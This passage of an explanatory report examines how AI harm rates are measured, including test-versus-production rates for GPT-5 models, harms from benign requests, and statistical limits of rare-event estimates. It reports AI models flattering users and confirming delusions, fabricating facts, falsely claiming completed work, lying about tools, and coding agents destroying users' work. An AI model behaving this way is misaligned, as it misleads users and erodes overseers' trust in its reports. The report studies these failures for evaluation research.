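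The rise on the test is less certain. Judging from one of the researchers' forecasts, the set appears to have roughly 300 conversations about non-violent wrongdoing. If it has as many about violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 failed on about five and GPT-5.1 on about 12. Chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten. With 1,000 conversations, the same percentages would mean 18 and 41 failures, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

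The test score for violent wrongdoing also moved in the opposite direction from the production rate in both later releases, so GPT-5 has the lowest failure rate of the four models on the test and the highest in production. These later reversals are weaker evidence. The rise in production from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, from 19.7 to 24.9, could be chance, and replay showed a fall. For GPT-5.4, replay correctly predicted a fall in production, but an earlier version of the replay, in the GPT-5.4 card, had led OpenAI to estimate a slight rise, from 19.8 to 22.9.

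#### Sexual content

GPT-5.2 failed less often than GPT-5.1 on the test, and it also produced less forbidden sexual content when both models continued GPT-5.1's conversations. GPT-5.2 therefore did better on both hard and representative prompts. The production rate rose for some other reason, so its disagreement with the test result is much weaker evidence that the choice of denominator changes the ranking.

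One possible reason is that users began asking for different things. GPT-5.2's replay rate was 37.8 per 100,000 on GPT-5.1's conversations and 100.3 on what appear to be its own. At face value, the new model lowered the rate by 18 per 100,000 and the new traffic raised it by 62. But the researchers were improving the replay method during the project, so the two figures may come from different versions of it. A new system prompt or another product change could also have raised the rate in production without affecting the replay.

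Much of the apparent conflict could be measurement error, because both the rise in sexual content and the fall in test failures are smaller when the figures come from other documents. The GPT-5.4 card puts GPT-5.2's rate of sexual content at about 59.5 per 100,000, while Williams and colleagues later reported 88.7. With the lower figure, the rise from GPT-5.1 would be 12% instead of 67%. The fall on the test is also smaller in the GPT-5.5 card, which gives failure rates of 6.7% for GPT-5.1 and 6.0% for GPT-5.2.

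#### Emotional reliance

Challenging Prompts doesn't cover emotional reliance, in which the model encourages a user to depend on it in an unhealthy way. OpenAI tests for this with simulated users who pressure the model over a long conversation, and measures the share of the model's messages that break its policy. That share fell from 4.7% for GPT-5.2 to 1.5% for GPT-5.4, while the rate in production rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000.

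This disagreement is larger than either of the others, and there are too many cases for chance to explain it. But replay also missed the rise, predicting a slight fall. As with sexual content, the requests or the production environment may have changed in ways neither method captured. The simulated conversations also differ from real ones in ways unrelated to the denominator. The simulated users follow a script written to cause trouble, and the test counts every reply in the conversation.

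### Converting one rate into the other

If the ratio between the two rates were roughly constant, a developer could measure one and calculate the other. The figures that Williams and colleagues give for GPT-5.4 show that it isn't:

| Harm | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Production, per 100,000 turns | Test rate divided by production rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
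| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | about 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | about 180 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

A developer who wanted to fix the most frequent problem first would start with harassment if they used the test results, but with sexual content if they used production data. Graphic violence ranks second on the test but fifth in production. The test found no failures on non-violent wrongdoing or extremism, although the judge flagged about 110 such replies in a sample of 700,000 production conversations. The two orders are still fairly similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.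 The test is therefore a reasonable guide to which harms are more common, but not to how common they are.

A high ratio can mean that difficult conversations of that kind are rare in ordinary traffic. It can also reflect safeguards outside the model. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it runs Challenging Prompts without these safeguards, while Sheahan and Carroll describe their production rates as including the full set. Suppose the safeguards stopped 90% of graphic violence and 10% of sexual content. They would raise the ratio for graphic violence tenfold and barely change the one for sexual content. The real blocking rates could be different, but the ratios could vary in this way even if hard requests for every harm were equally common.

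Using a separate conversion factor for each harm doesn't solve the problem either. For violent wrongdoing, the test rate is about 50 times the production rate for GPT-5 and about 210 times for GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues tried a more flexible conversion in order to turn test scores into forecasts. For each harm, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the two rates:

log(production rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

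They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's test score to forecast its production rate. α would be positive if a higher failure rate on the test meant more harm in production. Recalculating the lines from the published rates gives an α of about −0.6 for violent wrongdoing and −1.0 for sexual content. For those two harms, the formula therefore predicts less harm in production from models that fail more often on the test.

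The pattern didn't hold for sexual content. GPT-5.4's rate rose both on the test and in production, so the formula predicted 53.9 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 110.2. For non-violent wrongdoing, it predicted 0.7 when the actual rate was 11.4, because GPT-5.4 had no failures on that part of the test. The formula did better on harassment, where it predicted 47.6 and replay predicted 36.5, against an actual rate of 63.4. Three earlier models are too few to fit a reliable line, so these errors don't rule out a useful conversion based on more data.

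The two methods also highlighted different harms in a later model. On Challenging Prompts, OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models performed much like their predecessors except on gore, a category it previously called graphic violence. The replay with GPT-5.6 Sol instead pointed to sexual content and mental health.

### Models from different developers

Rankings based on targeted tests and on everyday conversations can also agree closely. For the WildChat replay of models from four developers, Sheahan and Carroll used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour, without giving it a list of categories. Since every model answered the same prompts, the result is a standardised rate over ordinary requests.

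They compared the resulting ranking with the one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to bring out serious faults such as deception, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight. Its scores therefore resemble a conditional rate, although the condition is a troubling scenario and not always a harmful request. For the eleven models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

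Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults that also appear in everyday conversations, such as complying too readily, making things up or following instructions badly. If so, the agreement is little evidence about rare and serious failures, because neither ranking would measure them.

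The result is easier to reconcile with the GPT-5 figures if the 11 models differ widely in overall quality, because a model that is better on every kind of request ranks higher with any denominator. Successive GPT-5 models are much closer in quality, and each is better at some things and worse at others. The WildChat and Petri scores also combine all kinds of misbehaviour, which could hide reversals on particular harms.

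Sheahan and Carroll warn that their judge may have favoured OpenAI's models, since it comes from the same company and follows similar policies. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed places. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. The comparison with Petri's scores is more reassuring because Anthropic's researchers produced them. Its smaller weakness is that Sheahan and Carroll took those scores from a published chart and had to infer the names of the unlabelled models from their release dates.

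Agreement was much weaker for individual harms. Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models by their WildChat rates and by their production rates for each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour. The average rank correlation was 0.57, even though both rates come from ordinary conversations. The same calculation for Challenging Prompts and production, using the four GPT-5 models and the eight harms other than extremism, gives an average of about 0.35. The correlations for individual harms range from −0.8 for violent wrongdoing to 0.8 for self-harm and non-violent wrongdoing.

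Much of the disagreement between Challenging Prompts and production might therefore appear between any two sets of conversations. Selecting hard cases may explain the rest, but with only four models per harm, the difference between 0.35 and 0.57 could easily be chance.

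## Which harms arise from benign requests, and who counts them?

Challenging Prompts covers nine kinds of forbidden content, which account for less than a fifth of the misbehaviour that OpenAI's judge found in GPT-5.4's production traffic. The rest consists of two kinds that concern vulnerable users and eight that are mostly forms of deception. Williams and colleagues give these rates:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.4 in production, per 100,000 turns |
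|---|---|
| The nine kinds in Challenging Prompts, added together | 274 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 32 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 5 |
| Fabricated facts | 322 |
| False claims of completed work | 259 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 247 |
| Lying about tools | 207 |
| Four rarer kinds, such as calculator hacking | 96 |

Fabricated facts (322) outnumber all eleven kinds of forbidden or sensitive content in the first three rows combined, which total about 312 even with some replies counted twice. The same was true of GPT-5.2, with 268 fabricated facts per 100,000 turns against a total of about 242.

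Williams and colleagues don't separate harmful requests from benign ones, so these figures don't give the benign-request harm rate, b. But a model can invent a search result whatever the user asks for. If it did so equally often for both kinds of request, and 1% of requests were harmful, 99% of the invented results would be in response to benign requests.

Researchers have known since at least 2020 that benign input can produce harmful output. That year, Gehman and colleagues got language models to produce toxic text from innocuous prompts. Toxic text is fairly easy to detect, but the harmful replies that chatbots give to benign requests are often polite and contain no forbidden content.

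### Missing safety warnings

A parent says they are packing melon balls for a 10-month-old's lunch and asks what else to include. A list of other soft foods would answer the question and break no content rule, but the child could choke on the melon. *SAGE-Eval* (Chen, Davidson and Lake, 2025) tested whether models volunteer the warning in cases like this. It turned 104 safety facts from reputable organisations into 10,428 scenarios in seven areas, such as medicine and outdoor activities. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 58% of the facts, though newer models may do better.

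The 58% is a share of facts, which can be very different from the share of answers. If passing a fact requires giving the warning in all 100 scenarios, a model that gives the warning 99% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the facts. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), which uses the same test, reports a "safety curve" instead of a single score. For each threshold, the curve shows the share of facts on which the model passes at least that proportion of prompts. This distinguishes a model that occasionally omits each of many warnings from one that never gives certain warnings.

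Every prompt in SAGE-Eval involves a hazard and most benign requests don't, so even the share of failed answers would not equal b. If one benign request in 1,000 involved such a hazard and the model left out the warning in a fifth of those cases, it would give 20 harmful answers per 100,000 benign requests, which equals the whole benign-request harm rate in the earlier chatbot example. How often real users ask such questions is unknown.

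Refusing a benign request may not prevent harm. A model that refuses to write malware prevents any harm its answer could have done, but a parent who gets no answer about lunch may serve the melon anyway. The consistency-training researchers instruct the model to include the safety information in its answer. They also use Safe-SAGE-Eval, a companion set of harmless questions on the same subjects, to identify models that have merely learned to refuse.

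Medical questions carry similar risks, but the scores that developers publish don't isolate dangerous answers. OpenAI's HealthBench grades answers to health questions against criteria for both quality and safety. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports scores of 56.5 out of 100 for GPT-5.5, 54.0 for GPT-5.4 and 57.7 for GPT-5. An answer can lose points for omitting something useful, so GPT-5.5's score doesn't mean that 43.5% of its medical answers are dangerous.

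OpenAI also adjusts the score for length, deducting about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. Of the five models in the card, GPT-5.1 scores highest before this deduction (64.2) and lowest after it (50.9). To obtain a harm rate, OpenAI would have to report how many answers contained dangerous advice or left out a vital warning.

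### Agreement that does harm

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

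OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the causes. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

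OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.
- In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new model.
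- Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users had responded well.

A test of harmful requests could hardly have caught this fault, because someone who is angry with a colleague and wants sympathy isn't asking for anything forbidden. The trial with real users also missed it, even though their requests were presumably ordinary. OpenAI says the trial lacked the right signals. Evaluators can find a harm in representative traffic only if they look for it, and user approval was a poor substitute for looking because users liked the behaviour that was hurting them.

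After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy to its launch tests and said it would treat issues such as deception, hallucination and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It had previously used its tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress.

#### Users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of distress and, separately, how often its model responds to them well. The table combines figures from that publication with one calculated row, the fall in bad replies on the hard test.

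| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Good replies on a hard test, before and after an update | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Fall in bad replies on the hard test | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall in bad replies in production | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
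| Fall in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The first two rows count users and messages regardless of how the model replied. Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied the shares of users by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and many presumably received good replies, so the totals don't measure how many people it harmed. The groups also overlap. The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

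The hard test uses more than 1,000 conversations in each area, chosen because they were likely to draw out bad answers. Like Challenging Prompts, it can't show the failure rate in production. It also can't show how much that rate improved, since bad replies about psychosis and mania fell by 89% on the test and 65% in production. The clinicians' figures are harder to compare with the others because their baseline was GPT-4o, while the other rows compare two versions of GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies, so a difference of a few points between two models' scores may depend on which clinicians the automated judge agrees with most.

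Multiplying the share of messages that show signs of a problem by the model's failure rate on them leaves out harms that arise from other messages. For example, a model can encourage emotional reliance in users who have shown no sign of it. OpenAI found signs of attachment in 0.03% of messages, or 30 per 100,000, and the failure rate in test conversations was 3%. Together these give about 0.9 bad replies per 100,000 messages. That should be too high, if anything, because the test conversations are unusually hard. Yet the rate for GPT-5.4 five months later was 32.1 per 100,000 turns, about 36 times as high and more than the 30 per 100,000 messages that showed signs of attachment. The two estimates concern different models and probably use different definitions, which may explain most of the gap.

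Requests from people in distress are hard to classify as either benign or forbidden. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and asks how to make it stop. The text of the request is benign, but ordinary help, such as tips for avoiding the aircraft, would reinforce the delusion. A request for a suicide method is forbidden, but the person most at risk is the one asking. A developer can learn little about how the model treats suicidal users or would-be poisoners from a conditional rate that averages the two groups. Emotional attachment can also build over weeks without any single message that an evaluator could label harmful.

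An evaluator can put these requests in a third class. Suppose 100 of the 99,000 benign requests in the chatbot example come from people in distress, and the model gives them 10 of its 20 harmful answers to benign requests. It then fails on 10% of their requests and about 0.01% of the other 98,900. The average of 0.02% doesn't show that the risk to people in distress is about a thousand times the risk to other users.

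When the report came out, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the improved model to 3 October, nearly two months after GPT-5 launched.

#### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, comes closer than OpenAI's figures to measuring harm from benign requests. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. It defines users as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these outcomes.

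A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic has a mild potential to distort the user's view of reality, while confirming a delusion about a government plot has a severe one. Since malicious users can't contribute to the harmful count, the result is roughly (1 − h) × b for this group of harms, except that the filter screens for the user's intent rather than for what the text requests.

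Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. For value judgements and actions, the severe rates were between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The most common mechanism for distorting reality was sycophantic agreement. In one cluster of conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' belief that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and treated technical glitches as proof. In another, it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word and told them when to send them.

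The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who follows bad advice may never return to say so.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development. Software development made up around 40% of the traffic, which lowered the overall rate.

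The percentages make the judge's severity ratings look more precise than they are. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The results also don't show that Claude is worse than ChatGPT. OpenAI's judge found reinforcement of delusions in only 5 of 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns, but a conversation can have many turns, and the severe category in the Claude study also includes fabricated information.

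Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to others, which fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o. Such conversations also became more common in the same feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. However, the people who leave feedback may have changed in that time, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

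### False claims

If a model is asked to check a contract, reads only the first page, and reports that it found no problems, the user may sign without knowing that the rest went unread. Williams and colleagues would class this as a false claim of completed work. They would class a made-up search result as lying about tools, and a guess stated with certainty as concealed uncertainty. All three are failures on ordinary tasks, and the user may have no way to notice them.

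The judge counts a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the claim is false. If a model repeats a medical myth and nothing in its reasoning contradicts it, the reply doesn't count. The rate of 322 per 100,000 therefore excludes honest mistakes, which may be far more common. False positives could also inflate the rate. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.5 card that its process for removing personal details from conversations may produce them in this category. For instance, the judge might mistake a replacement name for one the model invented.

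OpenAI measures honest mistakes separately, in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. According to the card, GPT-5.5's individual claims are 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contain an error only 3% less often. The difference arises because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per reply. Suppose that an old model makes 10 claims in each reply and gets 5% of them wrong, while a new model makes 12 and gets 4% wrong. If the errors are independent, the share of replies with at least one error barely changes:

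old model: 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

new model: 1 − 0.96^12 ≈ 39%

The error rate per claim has fallen by a fifth, but a user is almost as likely as before to receive a reply containing an error. If one false claim is enough to do harm, the per-reply rate is closer to the user's risk than the per-claim rate, which measures the model's accuracy.

### Damage by agents

An agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. Suppose that a programmer and a coding agent are editing the same files, and the programmer asks the agent to undo its changes. If the agent restores the old versions of the files, it also wipes out the programmer's work. OpenAI tests for this kind of accident, and the GPT-5.5 card gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

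| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Preserved the user's work in long, difficult tasks | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Undid its own changes perfectly in those tasks | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex does slightly better than GPT-5.4 on the general test but far worse at preserving the user's work in long tasks. A conditional rate on benign requests therefore depends on which requests the evaluator selects, as does a rate on harmful ones. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.57 doesn't mean that users lose their work 43% of the time. When OpenAI replayed ordinary coding sessions from its own staff, the judge found serious misbehaviour of any kind, including lost work, in only 0.01% of them. The replay still showed a milder version of the same fault, in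 that GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to treat existing work as its own and to start changing things when the user had only asked a question.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer for the user. The researchers look for harmless instructions that lead an agent to do something unsafe, such as exposing confidential information. They exclude instructions that ask for the harm, cases in which someone has planted malicious text for the agent to read, and what they call general mistakes, in which the agent understands the task but makes an error in carrying it out. When the agent's reasoning is available, it must show a coordinated effort towards a harmful outcome for the case to count. The results would therefore leave out a user whose files disappeared because the agent clicked on the wrong folder.

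Agents also fail to act on dangers that they can recognise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to take some action, such as uploading a file. The situations in each pair are identical except for one fact, such as whether a policy permits the upload. The researchers asked six models to allow or block the action and, in a separate test, let them choose what to do next. The table shows two of the models with the largest gaps:

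| | Safe version | Unsafe version |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash blocks the action when asked for a verdict | 0.6% | 59.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash takes the action when free to choose | 100% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocks the action when asked for a verdict | 0.4% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes the action when free to choose | 100% | 89.2% |

GLM-4.7-Flash blocked most of the unsafe actions when asked for a verdict, then took nearly all of them when left to continue the task. In all six models, the safety fact influenced actions less than verdicts, though the gap was much smaller for some. Presenting the choice as a safety checkpoint increased the fact's influence on every model, by 8 to 29 percentage points. The experiment covers only the agent's first action. Several of the models are also small or built for speed, so the strongest models may behave differently. Still, a developer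 that tests an agent by asking whether actions are safe could badly underestimate b.

### What should a safety score include?

Evaluators disagree about whether all harms from benign requests belong in a safety score. Counting every error with bad consequences as a harmful output makes the score partly a measure of competence, but if evaluators count only policy violations, the score omits injuries caused by outputs that violate no policy.

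The best argument for the broad definition is that the injury is the same whatever caused it. A child who chokes on a melon ball is hurt just as badly when the parent's question was innocent and the answer broke no rule. Developers also tend to find the faults they look for. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's blocking tests concentrated on malicious users, and the company missed a fault that affected ordinary users. A broad definition also prevents a developer from lowering its harm rate by rewriting its policy.

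Taken literally, though, the broad definition covers almost any mistake. A wrong tax calculation can ruin someone, and a bug in a program can shut down a hospital. The judge would have to guess at consequences it can't see, and a developer could report a safety improvement because its model had got better at arithmetic. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, cites earlier research showing that apparent progress on safety can be hard to separate from progress in general ability.

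Greater competence can also make an agent look more dangerous. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), agents failed at 35% to 49% of tasks before they could do harm, for example because they couldn't log in or download a file. Suppose two agents behave unsafely in half of the tasks where they get far enough to do harm. If one gets that far in 51% of tasks and the other in 65%, their unsafe rates over all tasks are about 26% and 33%, and the less competent agent looks safer only because it fails early more often. *OpenAgentSafety* avoids this by excluding these early failures from the denominator, and finds unsafe rates from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini. These rates make the agents' behaviour easier to compare, but they don't measure how often a user who assigns a task will come to harm.

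The narrow definition lets a judge check a reply against a written policy without guessing what happened next. The score is also easier to interpret, because it doesn't mix a model's willingness to help a poisoner with its knowledge of toddlers' diets. But the narrow definition depends on the policy being complete. OpenAI's standard safety tests did not cover emotional reliance before October 2025, so their scores would not have reflected the users who were becoming dependent on ChatGPT.

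Many harms from benign requests don't come from ignorance, which also weakens the objection about competence. A fabricated fact counts only when the model's reasoning indicates that the claim is false. The GPT-4o update went wrong because of what OpenAI rewarded, and GLM-4.7-Flash took actions that it would have blocked if asked. On SAGE-Eval, Chen, Davidson and Lake found that a model's score correlated only weakly with its general capability or training compute. One compromise could be to count an error only if the model knew enough to avoid it. That would include most of these cases and exclude honest mistakes, but a judge often couldn't apply it without access to the model's reasoning.

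Reporting b separately makes the choice less consequential. In the chatbot example, the model gave 50 harmful answers to harmful requests and 20 to benign ones. Suppose that a broader definition adds 300 false claims to the second group, which is close to GPT-5.4's rate of fabricated facts:

| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rate (c) | 5% | 5% |
| Benign-request harm rate (b) | 0.02% | 0.32% |
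| Unconditional rate (u) | 70 per 100,000 | 370 per 100,000 |
| u after the developer halves c | 45 per 100,000 | 345 per 100,000 |

Halving the conditional rate is a major improvement in resistance to misuse, but it reduces u by 36% under the narrow definition and by only 7% under the broad one, which a reader could mistake for noise. A reader who sees only c learns nothing about the 320 harmful answers to benign requests. If both rates are reported, people who disagree about false claims can still agree on how the model handles requests for malware. *Safety, or Just Capability?* makes a related point about tests in general, that validity is a property of a particular interpretation and use of a score, not of the test.

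To report a separate rate for benign requests, b, evaluators must decide whether requests from people in distress count as benign. A single figure would also count a model's false claim to have tasted a recipe the same as its agreement with someone's persecution delusion. Evaluators could instead publish b for each kind of harm, as Williams and colleagues do for all traffic, and grade each by severity, as Sharma and colleagues do. But every division leaves fewer cases in each group, and some of these harms already occur only a few times in 100,000 replies.

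## How far can a very low rate be trusted?

A published rate of a few harmful replies per 100,000 can be wrong because the sample was too small or because the judge mislabelled some replies. Both problems are much less serious on a test of harmful requests, where a model may fail one time in ten.

### Small samples

Suppose an evaluator checks N randomly chosen replies and finds nothing harmful. The true rate, p, could still be above zero. If the replies are independent, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

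(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 harmless replies in a row, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per 100,000. To show that the rate is below 1 per 100,000, the evaluator needs 300,000 in a row.

A count of zero also makes it hard to compare two rates as a ratio. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by adding half a harmful reply to every count, so zero in 200,000 becomes 0.25 per 100,000. The upper bound for the same sample is 1.5 per 100,000, six times as high.

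When a sample does contain harmful replies, the precision of the estimated rate depends mainly on how many there are. Ten in 100,000 are consistent with a true rate from about 5 to 18 per 100,000. With a hundred in a million, which is the same observed rate, the range narrows to about 8 to 12 per 100,000.

Comparing two models takes larger samples still. The number of replies needed from each is roughly:

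n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the models are equally safe. The 0.84 gives the comparison an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called 80% power. Telling a failure rate of 10% from one of 15% takes about 680 replies per model. Telling 10 per 100,000 from 15 per 100,000 takes about 780,000 replies per model, even though the ratio between the rates is the same.

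Conditional tests are appealing in large part because they need far fewer replies. A small team could read 1,360 replies by hand, but not 1.6 million. Williams and colleagues had about 200,000 conversations for each of three of their four models. A comparison using samples of that size would miss a rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000 about 70% of the time.

#### Failures that nobody has defined

The 3/N bound assumes that a single occurrence is enough to reveal a problem. An automated audit that looks for new kinds of misbehaviour may need several examples before it recognises a pattern. The limit of about three per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues gave for GPT-5.4 allows for ten occurrences of each new kind and at most ten new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which allows 0.5% for each. Their detection limit is the rate at which:

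P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N replies) = 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

Counts of rare, independent events approximately follow a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count. The chance of fewer than ten occurrences falls to 0.5% when the expected count is 20. With about 700,000 conversations, the limit is therefore 20 / 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000. The table shows how each requirement raises this limit.

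| What the audit must achieve | Expected count needed | Limit per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of at least one occurrence | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 95% chance of at least ten | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| 95% chance of at least ten for each of ten new kinds | 20.0 | 2.9 |

If the audit recognised only half of the occurrences, the limit would double to 5.7 per 100,000. Even a failure with a rate just below the published limit would happen almost 29,000 times a day on a service that sends a billion replies daily.

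### Mistakes by the judge

A larger sample doesn't correct a judge's mistakes. How often the judge makes them depends on its sensitivity (s), the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its false-positive rate (f), the share of harmless outputs it flags.

Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are harmful, and a judge catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless replies. It flags those 10 and about 100 harmless ones, so the evaluator reports about 110 per 100,000, eleven times the true rate. Labelling ten million replies would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about eleven times too high.

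If the evaluator knows s and f, algebra can recover the true rate, r. The earlier formula for the share of requests that a classifier flags works for replies too:

flagged rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Collecting the terms that contain r gives:

flagged rate = f + r × (s − f)

Subtracting f and dividing by (s − f) then gives the correction:

r = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the formula gives (0.110% − 0.100%) / (100% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.010%, or 10 per 100,000. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it assumes a judge better than random guessing, which requires s to be greater than f.

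#### When the correction breaks down

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when a judge is barely better than guessing. The judge in the example is excellent, with a denominator of 0.999, and the correction is unstable anyway. The trouble is in the numerator, which subtracts two nearly equal numbers. For a flagged rate of 110 per 100,000, the answer depends on f as follows:

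| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 20 |
| 0.10% | 10 |
| 0.11% | 0 |
| 0.12% | −10 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in f can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. To measure f, the evaluator has to run the judge on replies that people have confirmed are harmless. If the judge wrongly flags 10 out of 10,000, the true f could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the corrected rate could be from about 60 per 100,000 to below zero. Measuring f to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 380,000 confirmed harmless replies, and the margin of error is then still as large as the estimated rate.

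Uncertainty about sensitivity affects the corrected rate less. If the judge catches 80% of harmful replies and the evaluator assumes 100%, the corrected rate is 8 instead of 10. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes adapting the mix of human-labelled examples to make the final estimate more precise. For a harm this rare, almost all of those examples should be harmless replies.

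The method quickly reaches its limit, as an example from another field shows. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that decided whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The judge wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Whenever it flagged less than 3.2% of pairs, the researchers set the corrected rate to zero. That is acceptable for something common, but 94 examples are far too few for a safety evaluator who wants to measure a rate of tens of cases per 100,000.

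Reusing a correction for a second model also requires the judge to make mistakes equally often on both, which may not be true if the models' styles differ.

#### Checking the flags by hand

A low flagged rate limits how many false positives there can be. Williams and colleagues' judge flagged 4.6 GPT-5.4 replies per 100,000 as extremism, so its false-positive rate for extremism can't be much above 0.0046%, even if every flag was wrong. But the published rates are the judge's own counts, and the researchers acknowledge that their measurement procedures "have been validated but may be imperfect", so many of those flags could be wrong.

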